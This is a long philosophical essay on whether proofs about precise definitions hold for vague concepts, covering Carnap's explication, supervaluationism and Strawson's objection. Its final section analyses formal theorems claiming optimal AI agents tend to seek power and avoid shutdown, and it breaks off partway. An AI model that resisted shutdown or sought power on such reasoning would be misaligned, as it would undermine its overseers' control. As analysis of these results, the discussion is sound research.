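# Does a proof about a precise definition hold for the vague concept it replaces?

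## Vague words, precise definitions and the step between them

To prove anything about harm, fairness or deception, a researcher must first replace the ordinary word with an exact definition. The proof then holds for whatever meets the definition, but it may not hold for what people meant by the word. Two areas of philosophy address this problem. One is the study of vagueness, which deals with words that have no sharp limits. The other is the study of explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's (1891–1970) term for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one for a stated purpose.

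If we define a heap as a pile of at least 1,000 grains, then dividing 1,999 grains between two piles always produces at least one heap. If neither pile were a heap, each would hold at most 999 grains, and the two together at most 1,998. The proof is correct, but people used the word "heap" long before anyone defined it by a number, and a thousand grains of wheat come to a few spoonfuls. Someone who has never met the definition might look at the two piles and see no heap, and it is unclear whether that person can learn anything about heaps from the proof.

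### Borderline cases

A predicate is an expression, such as "is a heap", that applies to some things and not to others. A vague predicate has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. One grain is clearly not a heap and a million grains clearly are, but for many numbers in between, a competent English speaker cannot say whether the grains are a heap.

The classic illustration is the sorites (from *soros*, a heap), an argument from ancient Greece that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997). One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not; if two do not, three do not; and after 999,999 steps, a million grains do not make a heap. Each step seems true because a single grain seems too little to matter. Mathematical induction, which carries a property from each number to the next, leads from apparent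 truths to a plain falsehood when someone applies it to the ordinary word. This is one practical reason why people who prove things want definitions. Under the definition above, the argument fails at the step from 999 grains, which are not a heap, to 1,000, which are.

Closer inspection does not settle a borderline case of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* contrasts it with the case of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese just by looking. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. With a borderline heap, there is nothing left to measure once somebody has counted the grains.

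Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, made the same point with an invented word. Suppose two rules give the whole meaning of "nice" as a word for numbers: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. The rules leave 13, 14 and 15 open, and on Fine's view a borderline question such as whether 14 is nice has no answer until someone adds to the meaning of the word. Now suppose instead that a number is nice if and only if it is above 15. Mathematicians might never prove whether there are infinitely many nice twin primes (primes that differ by two), but that question is not vague. It is about an exact concept, so it has an answer even if nobody finds it.

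Some philosophers, including Timothy Williamson, hold that the meaning of "heap" is complete and that people's overall usage gives the word an exact boundary, which nobody can discover. If they are right, we can't tell whether a precise definition matches that boundary, so a proof about the definition still might not hold for heaps. A cutoff at a round number like 1,000 would match the boundary only by luck. Most theorists of vagueness think instead that the word's meaning leaves the boundary undecided.

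### Carnap's procedure

Carnap gave his fullest account of explication in 1950, in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. He called the inexact concept the explicandum and the exact concept that replaces it the explicatum. As Österblom (2025) recounts in *Broadening Explication*, one clarifies the explicandum before defining anything, by giving examples and stating which uses one has in mind. Someone who wants an explicatum for "salt" explains that she means the stuff in the kitchen, not the wide class of compounds chemists call salts. Someone interested in "true" explains that he means the word as it applies to statements and reports, not as in "a true friend". Carnap thought that philosophers very often neglected this step and tried to say what causality or justice is without first clarifying the term.

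Skipping the step between a vague word and its precise definition can ruin a proof. In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel showed that several plausible principles about when evidence confirms a hypothesis together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's explanation was that "confirms" covered two concepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* (a supplement to its entry on Carnap). Evidence can leave a hypothesis with a probability above some threshold, or it can raise the hypothesis's probability. With a threshold of 0.9, evidence that lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.93 confirms the hypothesis in the first sense but not the second. Some of the principles behind the absurd result concern the threshold and others concern the increase, so the derivation switches from one concept to the other. This mistake is easy to make, and Carnap admitted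 that he had failed to keep the two concepts apart in some parts of his own first edition.

Once the explicandum is clear enough to work with, one specifies the explicatum by giving rules for its use, most often a definition. For example, the concept of sodium chloride can replace that of kitchen salt. Carnap judged an explicatum by four requirements, each a matter of degree. It should be similar to the explicandum, in that people can use it in most cases where they have used the old concept. It should be exact, with explicit rules that tie it into a well-connected system of scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, by which Carnap meant useful for stating many general truths, either empirical laws or, for logical concepts, theorems. And it should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

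In this scheme, a precise concept need not be very similar to the vague one it replaces. Carnap's example was "fish", an everyday concept that once included whales and seals. Zoologists could have defined an exact concept that kept them in, but they chose one that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills throughout life. These animals have far more in common, so zoologists can make more general statements about them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives a milder example. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition of "planet" that kept eight of the nine familiar planets and excluded Pluto.

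Everyday usage may also drift towards the definition. Carnap imagined entering the same moderately heated room twice, first from an overheated room and later from the cold outside. The room feels warmer the second time, though the thermometer shows no change. In the older sense of "warmer", based on how things felt, it was warmer. People now conclude that their senses misled them. Speakers can come to defer to a definition in this way, so its agreement with current usage doesn't show that it matched the word when someone first proposed it.

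Carnap refused to call an explicatum correct or incorrect because a problem of explication starts from an inexact concept, which leaves no exact fact for the solution to match. If somebody asks for the product of 3 and 5, by contrast, the question is exact enough to determine the answer. Carnap wrote that asking whether the solution to a problem of explication is right or wrong "makes no good sense". One can still ask whether it is satisfactory, or more satisfactory than a rival, and the answer depends on the purpose. An official who drafts rules for a whaling fleet may have good reason to group whales with fish, even though zoologists don't.

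Carnap required a definition to be fruitful, and he counted theorems in its favour. A definition may therefore be accepted because it makes proofs possible, and those proofs may require departing from the word's ordinary meaning. In that case the theorem is a reason to value the definition but not evidence that the definition fits the word. The philosopher P. F. Strawson complained that replacements of this kind merely change the subject.

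### Drawing the line in more than one place

Supervaluationism, a leading theory of vagueness, keeps the ordinary word and considers every reasonable way of making it precise. A precisification draws a sharp boundary for a vague word, such as a minimum of 1,000 or 2,000 grains for "heap". An admissible precisification preserves the word's clear cases, its clear non-cases and its fixed links to other words. A minimum of two grains is inadmissible, since two grains are clearly not a heap. A rule that counts 1,500 grains as a heap but not 1,600 in a pile of the same shape is also inadmissible, because anything that has more grains than a heap and is otherwise like it is also a heap. Fine called truths of this sort, which hold even among borderline cases, penumbral connections. In his example, a blob is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are each neither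 clearly true nor clearly false, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, since no admissible precisification of the two words lets both apply to one thing.

A sentence is super-true if it is true on every admissible precisification, and super-false if it is false on every one. Supervaluationists equate plain truth with super-truth and plain falsehood with super-falsehood. On this view, as Varzi (2007) explains in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, a sentence that is true on some precisifications and false on others has no truth value. (One odd result is that an "either-or" sentence can be super-true although neither half is.) Suppose that 1,000 and 2,000 are both admissible cuts for "heap". Then the opening theorem does not yield a super-truth. If the cut is 1,000, any division of 1,999 grains into two piles leaves a heap, but if it is 2,000, no division does, since even the undivided grains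 fall short. If we start with 10,000 grains, however, one pile must hold at least 5,000, which makes it a heap on any cut up to 5,000, including both of these. Varzi calls it notoriously hard, in practice and in principle, to say which cuts are admissible. Part of the trouble is that the clear cases have no clear boundary either.

### The bridge premise

With these terms in place, the reasoning that leads from a theorem to a conclusion about an ordinary concept has three lines:

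1. The theorem holds of everything that meets definition F.
2. F stands in a suitable relation to the informal concept C.
3. So the claim holds of C.

Line 2 is the bridge premise, which links the formal definition to the informal concept and which the theorem does not prove. In the simplest case, the premise is that everything C applies to also meets F. Authors often leave it unstated, which is easy to do when F and C share a name.

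In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no machine of a certain precisely defined kind can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is valid. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether any mechanical method could do so. To answer their question, even this famous result needs the further premise that such a machine can compute whatever a person could work out by a mechanical method. De Benedetto (2023), in *Carnap's Geometrical Methodology*, accordingly treats Turing's definition as an explication of the intuitive notion of computation.

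A proof checker is a program that confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from the axioms, the definitions and the lines before it. It can certify line 1 but not the bridge premise, because that premise relates the precise definition to the vague concept, which is not part of the formal language. De Benedetto quotes the philosopher Howard Stein's point that the explicatum belongs to a formal framework and the explicandum to talk outside it, so every question about how the two are related is external to the framework.

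One might try to bring the informal concept into the formal system by writing down conditions that it must satisfy, as mathematicians did with the ordered pair. They wanted two pairs to be equal only if their first members are equal and their second members are equal. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of the pair (x, y) as the set {{x}, {x, y}} provably meets this condition, and a proof checker will confirm that it does. The checker will also confirm that {x} is a member of (x, y), but nobody considers this a discovery about pairs, because it is a by-product of Kuratowski's construction. Whether the equality condition captures everything that people wanted from ordered pairs is again a question about their purposes. The bridge premise is now the claim that the written conditions are the right ones.

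Formalising a theory of vagueness does not help either. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic* is a file written for the proof checker Lean and titled after Fine's article. It applies the definition of super-truth to gradable words, with thresholds as the precisifications, and derives results about the sorites and about pink and red. Lean can confirm the derivations, but finding out whether English speakers use "tall" as if it came with a set of admissible thresholds requires studying English speakers.

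There can still be evidence for a bridge premise. The philosopher Patrick Maher, defending Carnap, argued that if the exact concepts in a formal sentence match their ordinary counterparts well in other cases, there is some reason to expect the formal and ordinary sentences to agree in truth value. He added that one can try to turn the formal proof into a parallel argument in ordinary terms and see whether it still looks sound. Schroeder and Preston (2019), in *Explication, description and enlightenment*, reject both suggestions. They argue that people turn to an exact concept for cases that ordinary usage doesn't settle, and that agreement in the clear cases is no guide to those. They also argue that if the exact concept differs considerably from the ordinary one, a proof about it doesn't answer the original question, and if the two hardly differ, one could have argued about the ordinary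 concept directly.

Schroeder and Preston seem to be right about borderline verdicts. Agreement about single grains and millions of grains does not show that 1,500 grains make a heap. Their dilemma is less convincing, because a definition can differ from a word in ways that do not affect a particular proof. The definition of a heap is sharp and the word is not, but the argument about 10,000 grains works with any cutoff up to 5,000, so it does not depend on the choice of 1,000. Schroeder and Preston would reply that one should then give the general argument and drop the definition. That is right for a two-line proof, but the exact version of a forty-page proof may be the only one that anybody can check. The task is then to find out which steps would still hold under a different definition.

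### Three senses of "transfer"

People who ask whether a theorem transfers to the ordinary concept C may be asking for different things. The most demanding is that the claim be true of C. For a supervaluationist, this means that the claim is super-true, or true on every admissible way of making C precise. The claim about 10,000 grains is super-true as long as no admissible cut lies above 5,000. Someone with a result this strong can state it in ordinary words without qualification, because it is true wherever the listener would draw the line.

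A weaker demand is that the claim not be clearly false of C, meaning that it is true on at least one admissible precisification. The theorem about 1,999 grains meets this demand because it holds with the cut at 1,000, but it meets no stronger one. It therefore rebuts someone who insists that such a division could not possibly leave a heap, but it doesn't justify asserting that the division does leave one.

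In the remaining sense, which is Carnap's, the claim serves the purpose for which people wanted C. De Benedetto describes explication as finding a concept that serves roughly the same purpose as the old one, but better by the standards of those who need it. Suppose someone wants to know which piles of wheat will outlast a pigeon's day of feeding, and no pigeon eats as many as 1,000 grains in a day. Then the small theorem is what she needs. If she divides 1,999 grains into two piles, one for each of two pigeons, at least one pile will have grains left in the evening. She does not need to know whether an English speaker would call either pile a heap.

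A claim can pass this last test and fail the others. "No fish suckles its young" was clearly false of the everyday concept of fish, which included whales, but it is true of the zoologists' concept and served zoology well. Conversely, it may be super-true that 10,000 grains in two piles leave a heap, but that is no use to someone whose birds eat 6,000 grains a day. Judging a theorem by its purpose therefore requires stating the purpose. Schroeder and Preston point out that Maher concedes that an explicatum replaces the ordinary concept only in certain contexts or for certain purposes. A definition of harm that lets a hospital compare two treatments might be useless to a court that has to decide who should pay damages.

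## Deciding whether the definition replaces the ordinary concept or describes it

A definition can describe a concept that people already have, or it can replace that concept for some purpose. Anyone using a theorem needs to know which of these its definition is meant to do, because the tests differ. Suppose a regulator of gas heaters decides that a heater harms someone if and only if it causes an injury that a hospital treats. If a heater burns down an empty cottage, it has plainly harmed the owner, but the definition doesn't count this as harm because no hospital treated an injury.

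If the definition is meant to describe what people mean by "harm", the cottage refutes it. If the regulator wants the definition only to decide which models to inspect first for health risks, the cottage doesn't matter, but the definition could still fail at that purpose. Suppose one model is popular on remote farms, where people treat their burns at home. Hospital records make this model look safe, so the inspectors leave it until last.

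Justus (2011), in *Carnap on concept determination*, also separates describing a concept from improving it. Intuitions about cases, studies of how speakers use the word and experiments on how people represent the concept can help describe it. They don't settle how to improve it, since current usage may be a poor guide to what would work better. Justus's main example is the stability of a community of species, which ecologists define in two quite different ways. On the first definition, a community's equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a community that starts within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. On the second, stability is the community's average total biomass divided by the standard deviation of that total, so a community that averages 500 tonnes with a standard deviation of 50 tonnes has a stability of 10.

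The Lyapunov definition belongs to a rich mathematical theory, but to apply it ecologists need an accurate model of the community, which they seldom have. The second definition uses biomass, which they can measure in the field, but it leaves out how a community responds to disturbance, which many would consider the point of the word. Each definition is useful, but a theorem about one may not hold for the other. In the classic predator-prey equations, for example, the equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, yet a large disturbance makes both populations swing between abundance and scarcity indefinitely.

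Besides proving the theorem, an author who claims that the definition describes the ordinary concept has to give evidence that it fits the concept in the cases the theorem covers. An author who replaces the concept can ignore many cases where the definition and the concept differ, but also has to say what the replacement is for and show that the definition serves that purpose.

An author makes a mistake by defending a definition as a replacement for the ordinary concept, then drawing conclusions as if it described that concept. The philosopher Frank Jackson gave an example in 1998. Suppose I define a free action as one where the agent would have done otherwise if he or she had chosen to. It follows easily that people sometimes act freely, even if earlier causes determine everything they do. Jackson remarked that this turns an interesting debate into an easy exercise in deduction. If I answer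 every counterexample by saying that this is just what I mean by "free", I can't then conclude that people are free in the sense the debate was about.

Even someone who wants to replace a concept has to describe it to some extent. Carnap wanted people to clarify the old concept with examples before they replaced it, and Miranda Vilchis argues in *Carnapian Explication and the Canberra Plan’s Conceptual Analysis* that this step is roughly the traditional analysis of ordinary concepts. A regulator who replaces "harm" still needs to know what people used the word for. The burnt cottage is therefore worth recording whether the definition is meant to replace the ordinary concept or describe it. It is a case where the definition differs from ordinary usage, and the regulator can ask whether that difference matters.

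### Strawson's objection and the replies to it

In 1963 Strawson objected that exact scientific concepts do not help someone who is puzzled by an ordinary one. He compared offering them to handing a physiology textbook to a man who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. People use ordinary concepts in kitchens, law courts and novels, while scientific concepts serve a narrower range of purposes. He argued that philosophical puzzles arise from the wider range of uses, so replacing the ordinary concept hides the puzzle without solving it.

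Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's critique of explication as a method in philosophy*, works through one of Strawson's own examples. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both warm and cold, and there seems to be no reason to say that only one of them is mistaken, so apparently the plate has neither property. If we talk about temperature instead of warmth, the argument fails, because a thermometer will show that at least one of them is wrong. But someone puzzled about warmth still doesn't know which step of the original argument was bad, or why it looked good.

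Carnap replied in the same volume by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for many jobs. A bacteriologist who needs extremely thin slices uses a microtome, a machine built for cutting them, and nobody complains that she has avoided the problem of how to use a pocketknife properly. As De Benedetto points out, Carnap also made clear in this reply that whether a concept is exact enough depends on the task.

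Maher (2007), in *Explication Defended*, sides with Carnap but thinks this reply fails. The bacteriologist's problem was never about pocketknives, whereas the person Strawson had in mind wants to understand the ordinary concept, which the pocketknife stands for. Suppose someone asks whether a piece of evidence makes a hypothesis more probable, in the ordinary sense of "probable". A new mathematical function doesn't answer the question until somebody explains how its values relate to that ordinary sense. Maher adds that one can't tell whether a new concept will serve the old purposes without understanding the old concept well.

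Maher's better reply is that work on the exact concept can help with the ordinary question without settling it. He suggests arguing from good matches elsewhere or translating the proof back into ordinary terms, but Schroeder and Preston reject both kinds of help. He also mentions that trying to write an exact sentence often shows that the ordinary one was incomplete. The philosopher Jean Nicod claimed that a law of the form "All F are G" becomes more probable when we find something that is both F and G. Trying to make this claim exact soon shows that its truth depends on what we knew beforehand, which Nicod didn't specify. Maher filled the gap by assuming that we knew nothing relevant. He then proved that the exact version of Nicod's claim is false, and argued that the proof still makes sense in ordinary terms.

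A simpler example shows how a favourable instance can make a law less probable. Suppose we assign a probability of 0.9 to there being no unicorns, 0.05 to a population that is all white, and 0.05 to an equally large population that is half white. "All unicorns are white" is true in the second case, and also in the first because there are no unicorns to break the rule, so its probability is 0.95. Then we meet a white unicorn. The meeting rules out the first case and is twice as likely in the second as in the third, so the probability of the law falls to two-thirds.

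Pinder agrees with Maher about the pocketknife but thinks that even the better reply leaves much of Strawson's objection unanswered, since people usually report only half of it. Strawson did object that replacing a puzzling concept with one made for science changes the subject. But he also accepted that it can help to build an exact concept as close as possible to the ordinary one. He thought the help comes from explaining, in ordinary language, how the two concepts are related. Maher's method avoids the charge of changing the subject because it uses both concepts side by side. It still relies on the explanation, because a claim that is false of the exact concept may be true of the ordinary one unless the two are alike in the relevant way.

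Pinder's own verdict is that Strawson underrated the exact concept, without which there would be no proof to reason from, but was right to insist on the explanation. Experiments can supply part of it. Pinder describes one by the philosopher Jonah Schupbach, who told people the contents of two urns and showed them balls drawn from one of the urns, without saying which. After each draw they marked on a line how well each urn would explain the results so far. Schupbach compared the marks with several formulas for the power of a hypothesis h to explain evidence e. The closest on average was

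(P(h given e) − P(h given not-e)) / (P(h given e) + P(h given not-e)).

If h has a probability of 0.75 given e and 0.25 otherwise, the formula gives 0.5. The experiment is good evidence about judgements of this kind, but most things people try to explain are very different from urns.

One can test whether a replacement abandons a problem by checking whether the problem still arises for the new concept. Pinder's example is the old argument that nobody knows they are sitting in an armchair, because a vivid dream could feel just the same. If we replace knowledge with true belief formed by a reliable process, the conclusion no longer seems to follow, but we haven't learned why it seemed to follow before. Other philosophers hold that the standards for "know" shift during the conversation. If we build this into the definition, each step of the argument is acceptable by some standard, but no single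 standard makes them all acceptable. This definition reproduces the puzzle and shows where the argument goes wrong, so Pinder thinks it might solve the problem even if it replaced the ordinary concept completely. The same check works for theorems. If someone offers a proof in answer to a worry about harm, the worry should still be a worry when restated with the defined term.

### Quine on what a replacement can ignore

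The philosopher W. V. Quine asked less of a replacement than Strawson did. On his view, we work out which uses of a troublesome expression make it worth having, then find something clearer that serves them. He called all the other features of the replacement "don't-cares". His model, as *Quine on Explication and Elimination* (2020) recounts, was the ordered pair, which seemed indispensable in science although philosophers could not agree what it was. Kuratowski's definition and an earlier one by Norbert Wiener both meet the one condition that mattered, about when two pairs are equal. They differ in other ways. For a pair (x, y), the set {x} is always a member of Kuratowski's pair but usually not of Wiener's. For Quine this difference makes neither definition wrong, since nobody wanted pairs for the sake of such facts.

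Quine took the same view of numbers. John von Neumann identified each natural number with the set of all smaller ones, while Ernst Zermelo identified each number after 0 with the set that contains only the number before it. So 1 is a member of 3 in von Neumann's version but not in Zermelo's, though both versions have infinitely many primes. Quine thought that any endless series would do as long as each member has only finitely many others before it, and that mathematicians could use whichever version suited their purpose.

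We can therefore ask whether a theorem's conclusion concerns a use of the concept that people cared about. For numbers, "There are infinitely many primes" does, but "1 is a member of 3" doesn't. This is much harder to judge for harm, because nobody has a short condition that captures everything people want from the word. A court may care a great deal about a use that a hospital can ignore. An author ought to list the uses that matter before giving the proof, since otherwise they can declare any awkward consequence a don't-care after seeing it.

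Quine also answered the complaint that explication abandons problems. He argued that if a new expression serves every useful purpose of the old one without giving rise to the puzzle, then the puzzle came from needless ways of talking and there was nothing more to solve. This argument is convincing for ordered pairs but less so for warmth, because people use the word partly to say how a plate feels, and thermometer readings do not serve that purpose.

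### Close and distant matches

Asking how the two concepts are related raises the question of how similar they should be. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that two reasonable demands conflict. A formal account should be faithful to the informal concept, or it is not an account of that concept. It should also reveal something that the informal concept did not, which they think requires a mismatch between the two. The problem resembles the older paradox of analysis, according to which an analysis cannot be both correct and informative, because a correct one merely repeats the concept. Carnap avoided that paradox by asking for similarity instead of identity, but some tension remains because he also wanted the new concept to be fruitful.

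Dutilh Novaes and Reck illustrate the benefits of distance with simple formulas that outperform experts. The Goldberg rule classifies psychiatric patients as neurotic or psychotic from their scores on a standard personality questionnaire. It is right in 70 per cent of cases, against 55 to 67 per cent for clinicians. The rule leaves out much that a clinician would consider, which may be why it does better. A doctor who has just diagnosed a disease is more likely to diagnose it in another patient the same day, but a formula always gives the same answer for the same scores. Dutilh Novaes and Reck accept that such rules are not quite explications, since they aren't mainly meant to form new concepts. Researchers could also count the rule's errors because they had diagnoses to compare it with, whereas for harm or deception there is often no separate record of the right answers. This makes it harder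 to tell whether a distant definition is an improvement or a mistake.

A definition can also move away from the ordinary concept over several steps. Dutilh Novaes and Reck trace the idea of a deductive argument from the debates in Plato's Academy to Aristotle's logic. Debaters often argued from analogy and example, but Aristotle required the conclusion of a deduction to follow necessarily, which excluded those arguments. His formal system then covered only arguments with two premises, built from sentences such as "All A are B" and "No A are B". Each step made the concept more exact, but a theorem about the final system covers only a small part of the arguments used in the debates. Someone who compares a definition only with the one before it could miss how much the earlier steps left out.

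For theorems, though, I think the tension is milder than the word "paradox" suggests, because people do not see everything that follows from what they already accept. A definition could agree with the ordinary concept in every case, and people could still learn something from a proof that derives a consequence that surprises them.

### Keeping the topic

Philosophers now discuss Strawson's worry mostly under the heading of conceptual engineering, the attempt to assess and improve concepts. According to McPherson and Plunkett (2024), the worry in this debate is that a shift of topic makes an objectionable "break". Sally Haslanger raised it in 2000 about her own project of redefining race and gender, which risked answering questions that nobody had asked. Unlike Strawson, she assumed that one can revise a concept to some extent without changing the subject, which leaves the question of how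 far the revision can go.

The history of two words makes such a limit plausible. In the thirteenth century "meat" meant solid food of almost any kind, and in the seventeenth "fish" included whales. The philosopher Sarah Sawyer pointed out that these changes seem different. Someone from the thirteenth century who told us that bread is meat would merely be using the word differently, while someone from the seventeenth who told us that a whale is a fish would seem to really disagree with us about whales.

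Herman Cappelen tried to explain sameness of topic by looking at when people say the same thing. Suppose a colleague calls Tom tall by the standards of the office, and a friend from his basketball club calls him tall by the club's standards. We may well report that they both said Tom was tall. On this account, words with different meanings can share a topic, and a revised definition keeps the topic if we could still report speakers before and after the change as saying the same thing. But our willingness to give such reports depends on how much the difference matters. A coach choosing players would not agree that the colleague and the friend had said the same thing. We therefore can't use these reports to decide whether a change is too large, because we have to decide that before we know whether to give them.

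Haslanger, Amie Thomasson and others have proposed instead that a revised concept keeps the topic if it serves the same function as the old one. This is close to Carnap's own view, and it gives a regulator something definite to check. But two concepts can serve the same function without being about the same thing. Suppose the function of "person harmed by a heater" is to settle who receives money from a fund. The fund could pay everyone who bought a recalled model, which might work well and cost little to run. But most of those buyers were not harmed, and "bought a recalled model" is not a concept of harm.

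Not everyone thinks the topic has to stay the same. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* (2020) accepts that changing the topic may leave people arguing only about words, but considers the risk often worth taking, and proposes that conceptual engineers mainly aim to change topics for the better. Mamin (2025), however, holds in *Sameness of Subject Matter in Conceptual Amelioration* that some revisions must keep the same subject matter, which is an especially strong kind of continuity. According to *The Old Problem Problem*, Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer after more than sixty years.

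A reader judging a theorem can look at the question it is supposed to answer. If a court asks whether a company harmed certain people, a theorem about something other than harm doesn't answer the question, however useful the new concept may be. A regulator that can choose its own questions may change the topic if it says so openly. Whether to keep the old word is a separate decision. "Hospital injury" would work as well as "harm" for the heater regulator and would mislead fewer people.

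### What a regulator wants from "harm"

Suppose the heater regulator lists four purposes for a definition of harm. The table shows how far the definition can depart from ordinary use for each purpose. Formal definitions of harm differ in many other ways, but this simple difference is enough to show why the list matters.

| Purpose | A departure it tolerates | A departure that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
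| Choosing which models to inspect first | Leaving out small burns, if owners of every model treat about the same share at home | Missing more injuries for one model than for another, as on the remote farms |
| Setting the highest rate of harm at which a model may go on sale | Counting people whom a hospital treats for very slight injuries | Leaving out slow carbon monoxide poisoning, which people often mistake for flu |
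| Deciding who receives compensation | Ignoring losses too small to be worth a claim | Leaving out the owner of the burnt cottage |
| Telling the public how safe a heater is | Hardly any | Anything that would surprise a reader who takes "harm" in its ordinary sense |

To choose which models to inspect, the regulator only needs to rank them by injury rate, so it can undercount injuries as long as it does so evenly across models. To set a limit, it needs the actual rate, or an overestimate if it would rather be too strict than too lax. To award compensation, it has to decide each person's case. When it makes announcements to the public, it relies on the ordinary meaning of the word, so the definition has to describe that meaning, and every counterexample is an objection to the definition.

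Now suppose an engineer proves, from assumptions we can grant, that a new shut-off valve keeps harm below one case a year for every 100,000 heaters. "Harm" again means an injury that a hospital treats. The proof is useful for setting the limit if nearly all serious injuries reach a hospital, but carbon monoxide poisoning makes that doubtful. The regulator could widen the definition to include anyone whose blood test shows poisoning, but then the engineer would have to check whether the proof still works. The proof is little help in choosing which models to inspect, however harm is defined, because it gives every model with the valve the same upper bound and doesn't rank them. A low rate also doesn't show whether a particular claimant's burn came from a heater. The regulator can tell the public that, for every 100,000 heaters with the valve, hospitals treat fewer than one person a year for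 an injury that a heater caused, but shouldn't claim that these heaters hardly ever harm anyone.

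## Separating the definition from the model's other assumptions

The engineer's proof about the shut-off valve depends on assumptions as well as on a definition of harm. Suppose the engineer assumed that the gas pressure never exceeds a certain limit. If a surge bursts the valve and ten people go to hospital with burns, the error is in that assumption, since the definition counts all ten as harmed. If people get carbon monoxide poisoning but never go to hospital, the valve may have worked just as the engineer described, and the error is in the definition, which doesn't count them as harmed.

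These failures need different repairs. A stronger valve would protect people from the surge but wouldn't get the poisonings counted, and a wider definition of harm wouldn't keep the valve from bursting. One can tell such failures apart by listing every defined term in the theorem and, separately, every assumption, then supposing that all the assumptions are true. If the theorem still doesn't answer people's original question, the problem is in a definition; otherwise, it was in an assumption.

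In the valve example, the definition is easy to separate from the model's other assumptions. This is harder for theorems about whether artificial agents tend to seek power, because some of their definitions contain assumptions.

### Power as average attainable value

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others have argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of this idea using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent receives whenever it is there. Later rewards count for less, because a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount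 rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible total discounted reward.

Write R(s) for the reward in state s and V*(s) for the highest total that any policy can earn from s onwards. The definition of power is then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward that the agent gets just for being in s, which it can't influence. The fraction in front converts a total into something like an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

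Suppose we draw each state's reward at random, uniformly between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states will choose the one with the higher reward, and the larger of two draws averages 2/3. With three such states the average is 3/4, so power increases with the number of options, as we would expect.

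However, the ranking depends on the distribution. If only the shutdown state ever carries a reward, shutdown has the most power. Turner and colleagues therefore avoided relying on a single distribution by considering all permutations of any reward function, which assign the same numbers to different states. They define one action as "tending" to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many permutations favour the first action as favour the second.

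For example, suppose an agent can end up permanently in a workshop, in a library or shut down, and the rewards 3, 2 and 1 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will choose shutdown in the two cases where shutdown has the reward of 3, and avoid it in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that agents that maximise average reward tend not to end up permanently in any one particular state if others are available. Since nothing leads out of the shutdown state, such agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a player that runs into a ghost reaches one final screen, but a player that survives can reach thousands of other lasting states. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most of them don't resemble the game's real score.

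The original theorem guarantees only that at least half the permutations go this way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the figure to three-quarters for a small environment with shutdown and three other resting places. The share can be higher when there are more alternatives to shutdown.

The action that leads to more power isn't always the one that tends to be optimal, so none of this is true merely by definition. For example, a traveller at a junction can take a direct road to two towns or a longer road to a third town, from which the first two are still within reach. The longer road gives more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because it keeps all three towns available. But it is best only for a traveller who likes the third town most, which happens one time in three. Turner and colleagues used an environment with this structure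 to show that seeking power can be a detour.

### The two lists

The table sorts the main ingredients of the shutdown result.

| Ingredient | List | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Power" is the average best value attainable from a state | Definition | An agent could have a great deal of it and no control over any person |
| "Shutdown" is a state that the agent can never leave | Definition | People can often switch a machine back on |
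| "Tends to" means for at least half of the permutations of any reward function | Definition | Some permutations may be far likelier than others |
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Assumption | Trained systems rarely do |
| The agent always knows which state it is in, and there are finitely many states | Assumption | Most real tasks hide part of the situation |
| Only long-run average reward matters | Assumption | An impatient agent might take a quick reward that leads to shutdown |

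Turner and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. They expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents, but this is not part of the theorem.

Optimality is both an assumption about what the agent does and part of the definition of power, because V*(s) is what the best possible policy would earn. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy on which you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that you have the power to win the lottery. Their remedy is to replace the optimal policy in the definition with the best policy that the agent knows about. Someone who relaxes the assumption about behavior but leaves the definition unchanged will describe a realistic agent that makes mistakes, but will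 still credit it with the power to do things it would never discover how to do.

### Goals that training leaves open

Designers train a system rather than pick its reward function at random, and training rules out many of the goals it might otherwise have had. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to take this into account. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit this training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

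Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which one available action shuts it down, and that it never visited any of the states it can reach from there during training. Rearranging the rewards of these new states doesn't change what the agent did in training, so every such rearrangement of a training-compatible goal is also training-compatible. Krakovna and Kramar use a rearrangement that swaps the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which is a state the agent can keep returning to.

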